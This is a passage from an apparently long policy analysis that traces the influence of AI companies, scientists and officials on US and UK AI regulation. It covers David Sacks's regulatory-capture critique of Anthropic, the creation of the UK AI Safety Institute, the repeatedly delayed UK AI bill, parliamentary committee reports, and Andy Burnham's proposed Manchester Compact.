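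Other AI executives made similar appeals that day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to humans, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for humans always to control AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside the companies as "chilly".

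Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue and one main family of models can easily absorb. A small company that adapts many models for business customers might have to pay those costs repeatedly. Rules that Anthropic could afford would then protect it from competitors.

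Much of Sacks's case depends on which companies the rules cover. In October he criticised a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He made a similar complaint on the day of Amodei's essay. Leading models now use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover a growing number of ordinary companies.

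This is a good objection to a fixed threshold but a weaker one to the November proposals, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Congress could also copy the $500 million revenue threshold from the state laws, but that may not satisfy small companies because, according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them compliance costs.

Sacks had other reasons to oppose the plan. In September he had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' responsibility (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). As a venture capitalist, he also has an interest in the success of small technology companies. These reasons don't make his argument about fixed costs wrong, but he would probably have opposed strict federal rules even if Anthropic had never asked for them.

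Some writers who want strong regulation also distrust Amodei's role. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow. These critics fear that the companies will write rules that are too easy on themselves, while Sacks's concern is that the rules will be too hard on everyone else.

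Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, nobody can yet show that Anthropic has captured federal policy, because policy has not shifted toward its proposals. Sacks is predicting capture, as Richard Olney did in his 1892 letter about the railroads. The proposals contain evidence for and against this prediction. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably seek immunity from lawsuits and freedom from state laws, and Amodei rejects broad versions of both. The speed limit would probably hurt the leading company most, since its rivals could catch up while it waited. But the October bill would have overridden state laws, and a general slowdown could help whichever company is ahead when it begins.

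### Scoring a builder that asks for rules

Measures of lobbying success usually count a strict law as a defeat for industry, on the assumption that companies want less regulation. That assumption does not hold for Amodei's requests. If Congress passed his five principles, Anthropic would get the highest score, and so would many scientists who have asked for outside testing for years. The law would be a defeat for Sacks, who is neither an AI company executive nor a scientist. A single score for "industry" would be meaningless because Anthropic would have won and some other technology companies would have lost.

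Credit for partial successes is just as hard to assign. Amodei writes that the White House accord of September 2026 advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had called for earlier that month. But the accord left out his main request, a slowdown. A coder who weighted each request equally would overstate his success.

Company executives also have more reasons than independent scientists to request laws they may not expect to get. An executive might request a law out of real concern, to reassure customers and employees, or to head off a stricter law. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture when it argues for regulation. Researchers can check whether a company keeps supporting a rule once legislators are close to passing it, though they cannot observe the company's motives. Altman, for example, later abandoned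 his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency.

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved toward stricter regulation. In a 2024 letter, it asked California to drop a planned regulator and to punish companies mainly after they caused harm. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model. If Congress created a regulator with that power in 2027, the law would count as a defeat for Anthropic judged by the letter, but as a complete success judged by the essay. In either case, Hinton and Bengio, who supported SB 1047, would be much closer to their goal. Anthropic's change of position may itself be evidence of the scientists' influence, if their warnings helped persuade Amodei, but it could equally reflect what the company had seen its own models do.

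## Tracing the UK's AI institute and its delayed AI bill

In 2023 the British government created an institute to test advanced AI models. In 2024 a new government promised a law on the companies that build them, and ministers planned to use it to make those companies submit models for testing. The institute still operates, but the government has never introduced the bill. Influence may have caused the delay, but it is harder to trace than influence on a new law because there are no successive drafts to compare.

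### How a taskforce for adopting AI became a testing institute

- **13 March 2023:** Rishi Sunak's government announces a taskforce on foundation models in a review of foreign and security policy.
- **29 March:** A white paper proposes to regulate AI through existing regulators, without a new law or agency.
- **24 April:** The taskforce receives £100 million, largely to help Britain build and adopt AI.
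- **24 May:** Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- **12 June:** Five days after announcing a safety summit, Sunak says the three companies will give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.
- **18 June:** The government names Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, as the taskforce's chair.
- **September:** The group becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce, with Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board.
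- **26 October:** Sunak announces that Britain will set up an AI Safety Institute, which launches at the Bletchley summit a week later.

Given these dates, scientists' warnings cannot have led Sunak to create the taskforce. He announced it before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, and in April ministers still spoke mostly about British industry. But the warnings could explain why the taskforce's focus shifted between April and September to testing for dangers.

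Many people were giving such warnings. Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times in April that companies were racing toward "God-like AI" and that governments should step in. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May, executives discussed existential threats with Sunak that month, and scientists and executives then signed the extinction statement together. These events all pass the hoop test because they happened before the change of purpose was complete. Hogarth certainly shaped the taskforce once he chaired it, but since ministers appointed him after he wrote that essay, they had probably begun to change direction already.

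It is unclear who first suggested that the British state should test models. In a 2021 paper, Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments to measure and monitor what AI systems can do. Under the coding rule for joint work, their paper belongs in the mixed group. In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair's think tank proposed a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. This proposal came too late to have inspired the taskforce, though it may have encouraged ministers to make it permanent. Neither proposal's similarity to what the government did is strong evidence of influence, because governments already require tests of drugs and aircraft and could have thought of testing AI themselves.

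Sunak's advisers may have mattered more than anyone who lobbied him. Matt Clifford represented Sunak in preparations for the summit and later prepared the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Henry de Zoete advised him on AI. Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, became the taskforce's research director. All three worked for the government, so a register of outside meetings would not show their contact with ministers.

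The best explanation for the institute combines the government's aims with agreement between AI companies and outside scientists. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety but said in his October speech that it would not "rush to regulate", and a testing body without legal powers suited both aims. Company influence is a weaker explanation because no company is known to have asked for such a body, although a voluntary institute was easier for companies to accept than a licensing agency. Outside scientists probably had more effect on the institute's priorities than on the decision to create it.

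In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham credited Sunak with establishing the institute, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). As Labour leader, Burnham had little partisan reason to praise a Conservative. His remark supports the view that Sunak made the decision, though it doesn't show who persuaded him.

### Testing by permission

The companies had a clearer influence on the terms of testing. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* reports that shortly before Bletchley, officials were still negotiating how much access they would get. The talks covered model weights, but Anthropic said that sharing them would have "significant security implications". It preferred to let officials use the model through an API, an online connection that gives them answers but not a copy of the model. Anthropic's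 security concern was reasonable, and the government had no legal power to insist.

It still has none. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill became less certain in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the justification as "because they're American companies".

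The institute regained its access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relies on a Telegraph report, says the Trump administration changed its mind. Washington may not have been the only obstacle, since *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Either way, Britain could not require the companies to take part, which the promised bill was meant to change.

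### Two years of postponements

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A House of Lords committee report had already called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had also said that Labour would replace the voluntary testing arrangements with legal duties.

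Kyle's department was expected to introduce a narrow bill before Christmas 2024. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reports that the bill would have required companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing. In early 2025, ministers delayed it until at least the summer. They then planned a broader bill for the next parliamentary session, probably after May 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. That session is now under way, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable.

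Some also complained about what the bill would cover. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness said the government wanted it to address "tomorrow's models, not today's", and feared it would do little about systems people already use, such as ChatGPT.

Most accounts of the delay in early 2025 attribute it to concern about how the United States would react. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* says that fear of a backlash from the new American administration had repeatedly held up the bill, and City AM adds that ministers didn't want to discourage investment by American technology firms. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* bases its claim about a wish to please President Trump on anonymous Labour sources who had spoken to the Guardian. City AM relies on three Labour sources, so these articles may all rest on the same few people.

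The government's public actions are consistent with their account. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation" in Europe. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, and days later Britain changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". Ministers gave other reasons for both decisions.

Copyright caused further delay. Board Stewardship reports that ministers added it to the planned bill after artists and others in the creative industries objected to the government's approach. The artists wanted stronger rules for AI companies, but by getting the bill widened, they probably slowed its drafting.

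### Documented requests and inferred ones

In a January 2026 answer to an MP, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan neither confirmed nor denied that AI companies had asked ministers to delay or weaken the bill. Ministers often answer such questions by pointing to the published lists of meetings, so it would be wrong to treat his reply as an admission.

A month earlier, a member of the House of Lords had asked how often ministers met OpenAI to discuss platform safety. According to the answer in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), there were six meetings with the company between January and June 2025. They covered support for businesses, public services and "UK AI policy", among other issues. The policy discussions could have included the bill, but the answer doesn't mention it.

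The documents that Tech.eu obtained under freedom of information law show that Anthropic asked to meet both Kyle and the then prime minister, Keir Starmer. Sam Altman brought OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to a meeting with Kyle on 10 February 2025, where they discussed digital government. Kyle asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a further conversation about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at any task. Tech.eu reports no company request about the bill, but officials had redacted the documents.

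The companies therefore had documented access to Kyle shortly before newspapers reported the delay. The claim that they used it to ask for a postponement is an inference. A company email asking for the postponement, sent before ministers decided on it, would be much stronger evidence.

On present evidence, the government's own aims best explain the delay. Ministers wanted investment and good relations with Washington, and a law aimed at a handful of mostly American companies threatened both. The influence of independent scientists doesn't explain the delay, because those who wanted binding rules did not get them. Agreement between scientists and company executives doesn't explain it either, because the two groups did not jointly ask for a delay.

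The builders' explanation remains possible in two forms. Companies may have influenced ministers without asking for anything, because ministers feared losing the companies' investment. Companies may also have lobbied the Trump administration, whose views then affected British policy. Neither form of influence would necessarily appear in British records.

### Parliament's calls for a law

Pressure for a bill grew in September 2026. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes an event in Parliament on 7 September where speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the institute. They also wanted safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament.

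The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the ban but was considering narrower measures on national security.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, made a much broader proposal. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator, duties for everyone from developers to users, bans on some uses, and prior approval for others that pose a high risk. The committee also noted that the institute has no statutory power.

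The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) mentions more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Google, Microsoft and Meta testified to the inquiry, as did a researcher from LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, was the committee's special adviser and probably had more contact with its members than a witness who appeared once.

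The committee's proposals resemble the EU AI Act, which sets levels of risk and bans some uses. The committee describes a foundation model as one trained "using self-supervision at scale" that "displays significant generality". Both phrases appear in the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which is smoking-gun evidence that the committee used the Act or a text based on it. "Self-supervision at scale" also appeared in the Stanford researchers' 2021 definition. University researchers' wording thus reached a British committee through the EU, but this doesn't show that the researchers influenced the committee's recommendations.

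The committee also complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their models. American technology companies had wanted the EU to place duties on those organisations. If they made the same argument in London, they did not persuade the committee.

The government resisted, and Narayan (2026) told another committee on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said around the same time that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese quotes the technology lawyer John Buyers as saying that this overstated the law and that copyright owners generally enforce their rights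 through civil lawsuits.

The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. Business Quarter reports that the reply emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. Sunak's white paper had taken the same approach in March 2023. The approach continued under a different party, which suggests that it did not depend on lobbying in any one year.

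*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Liam Byrne's Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had identified ten gaps in Britain's rules two days before the reply. The gaps include the lack of legal powers to obtain models for testing, require incident reports or stop a company from deploying a model.

### Whose ideas are in the Manchester Compact?

On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will agree to at their November 2027 summit. Business Quarter reports that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Sobel had proposed a British law as the first step toward international rules.

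The table compares the four principles in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) with earlier proposals. The last column lists related powers or duties that Byrne's committee found missing from British law and that the four principles do not promise.

| Principle | Earlier proposals it resembles | Related legal measure |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Byrne's committee on controls over training and internal use | Power to halt deployment |
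| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Both parliamentary committees on transparency or incident reports | Mandatory incident reporting |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Byrne's committee; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; the Future of Life Institute | Statutory access to models |
| AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Byrne's committee on models that nobody can recall after release | Liability and redress for harm |

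Byrne told Burnham that the principles "echo" his committee's report, which had come out 12 days earlier. The report could have influenced the principles, given the timing, but Byrne has an interest in saying it did, and most of the ideas had been circulating for years.

Burnham gave a different account, saying the proposal came from conversations with AI companies, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and said even people in the companies now thought intervention was necessary. He also told the MPs that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail missing from his office's written summary. Amodei had called for embedded evaluators in September, so this is the best sign of an AI executive's influence on the proposal. It isn't proof, because the institute or someone else could have suggested the same arrangement.

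Officials also played a visible part. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) came from the institute's two directors, one of whom is Sunak's former adviser. In the passages Burnham read out, they warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. Sunak's decision in 2023 had given a later prime minister his own source of technical advice, so he did not have to rely only on companies or outside scientists.

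*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) shows that Burnham was already seeking an international agreement on 22 September, so neither the letter nor the weekend calls can explain why he wanted one. They may have affected the principles and the urgency of his language, but events at home may have done so too. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and a recent attack on Britain's welfare department appeared to have involved AI.

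Burnham named no independent scientist as a source, although outside researchers may have reached him through the institute. His proposal is closest to what several groups already agreed on, and it postpones the most contested question, which is what the state may force a company to do. If a British bill waits for the 2027 summit, it will arrive more than three years after Labour promised it. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to introduce some safeguards before then.
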